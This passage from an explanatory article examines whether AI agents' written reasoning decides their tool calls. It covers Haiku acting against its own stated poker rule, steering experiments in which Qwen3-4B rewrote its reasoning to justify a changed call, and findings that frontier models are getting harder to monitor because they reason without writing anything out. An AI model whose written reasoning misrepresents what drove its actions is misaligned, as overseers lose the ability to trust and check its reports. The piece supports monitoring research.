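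Errors were more common in the reasoning before the decision. In a further test, Haiku had to write its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning it needs for a bet to pay off), its rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one case, it wrote a chance of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167, and a rule to raise if the chance exceeded the odds by more than 0.05. By that rule it should have raised, but it decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength". Misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, and 8% of DeepSeek's.

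Haiku erred on the side of caution in 99.5% of the cases where it misapplied a rule, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. In the record for the flight task, the equivalent error would be to write that the delay is 180 minutes and the limit is 120, then confirm the pickup because the delay seems manageable. The call would match the stated branch, so software would have to compare the branch with the numbers to catch the error.

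Poker offers only a few moves, and the decision line came immediately before the action, so it was easy for the two to agree. Models do worse when they have to turn a judgment into a real tool call. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) used tasks that all required a tool, and compared how often models recognized the need for a tool but didn't call it with how often they called it after judging it unnecessary. The first mismatch was more common by 42.6 percentage points in the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, but by only 2.0 points in the version that thinks before it answers. Reasoning apparently helped that model mainly by turning correct judgments into calls, the step where some Llama models failed in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

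### Whether the reasoning decides the call

Even if an agent's reasoning always matched its calls, the model might have chosen the call first and then written reasoning to fit. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained simple classifiers on hidden states to predict whether each model would call a tool. Using hidden states from before the model wrote any reasoning, the best classifiers ranked a case that would end in a call above one that wouldn't more than 90% of the time.

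A tool call can be predictable before the model has decided to make it. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, for example, the call is easy to predict. The researchers therefore changed the models' hidden states, adding or subtracting the average difference between the states in cases with and without a call. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of the decisions of models that were reasoning, depending on the model and test, while a similar change in an unrelated direction reversed none.

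The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. After the change, it noted the same limitation but then treated the volume control as a way to play the song, and set the volume to 100. A person reading that reasoning would see a poor argument but not the change that caused the call.

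However, the researchers kept applying the change both while the model reasoned and while it wrote the call. The experiment shows that written reasoning can justify a decision that came from elsewhere, but it does not show that reasoning normally has no influence on the decision.

Other measurements suggest that whether a decision forms before or during reasoning depends on the decision. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), unnecessary calls were hard to predict from Qwen3-4B's hidden states before the model reasoned and much easier to predict afterwards. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.083 to 0.676. Failures to make a necessary call were fairly easy to predict even before the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) likewise found that a model's decision whether to intervene became readable only towards the end of its reasoning, but was readable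 at once when the model didn't reason. A template or a required field has a better chance of changing a decision that forms during the reasoning.

These are small models, and larger ones can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

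Working out whether a flight is more than two hours late is far easier than that, so a frontier model could choose the branch without using its written record. A developer can test this by editing the record before the agent makes its call. If software changes the branch from "reschedule" to "confirm" and the agent reschedules anyway, the written branch did not determine the call. That could be a good sign if the agent noticed that the branch contradicted the recorded delay. To tell the difference, the developer could change the recorded delay and the branch together, so that the false record is internally consistent, and remove the original landing times from the agent's context.
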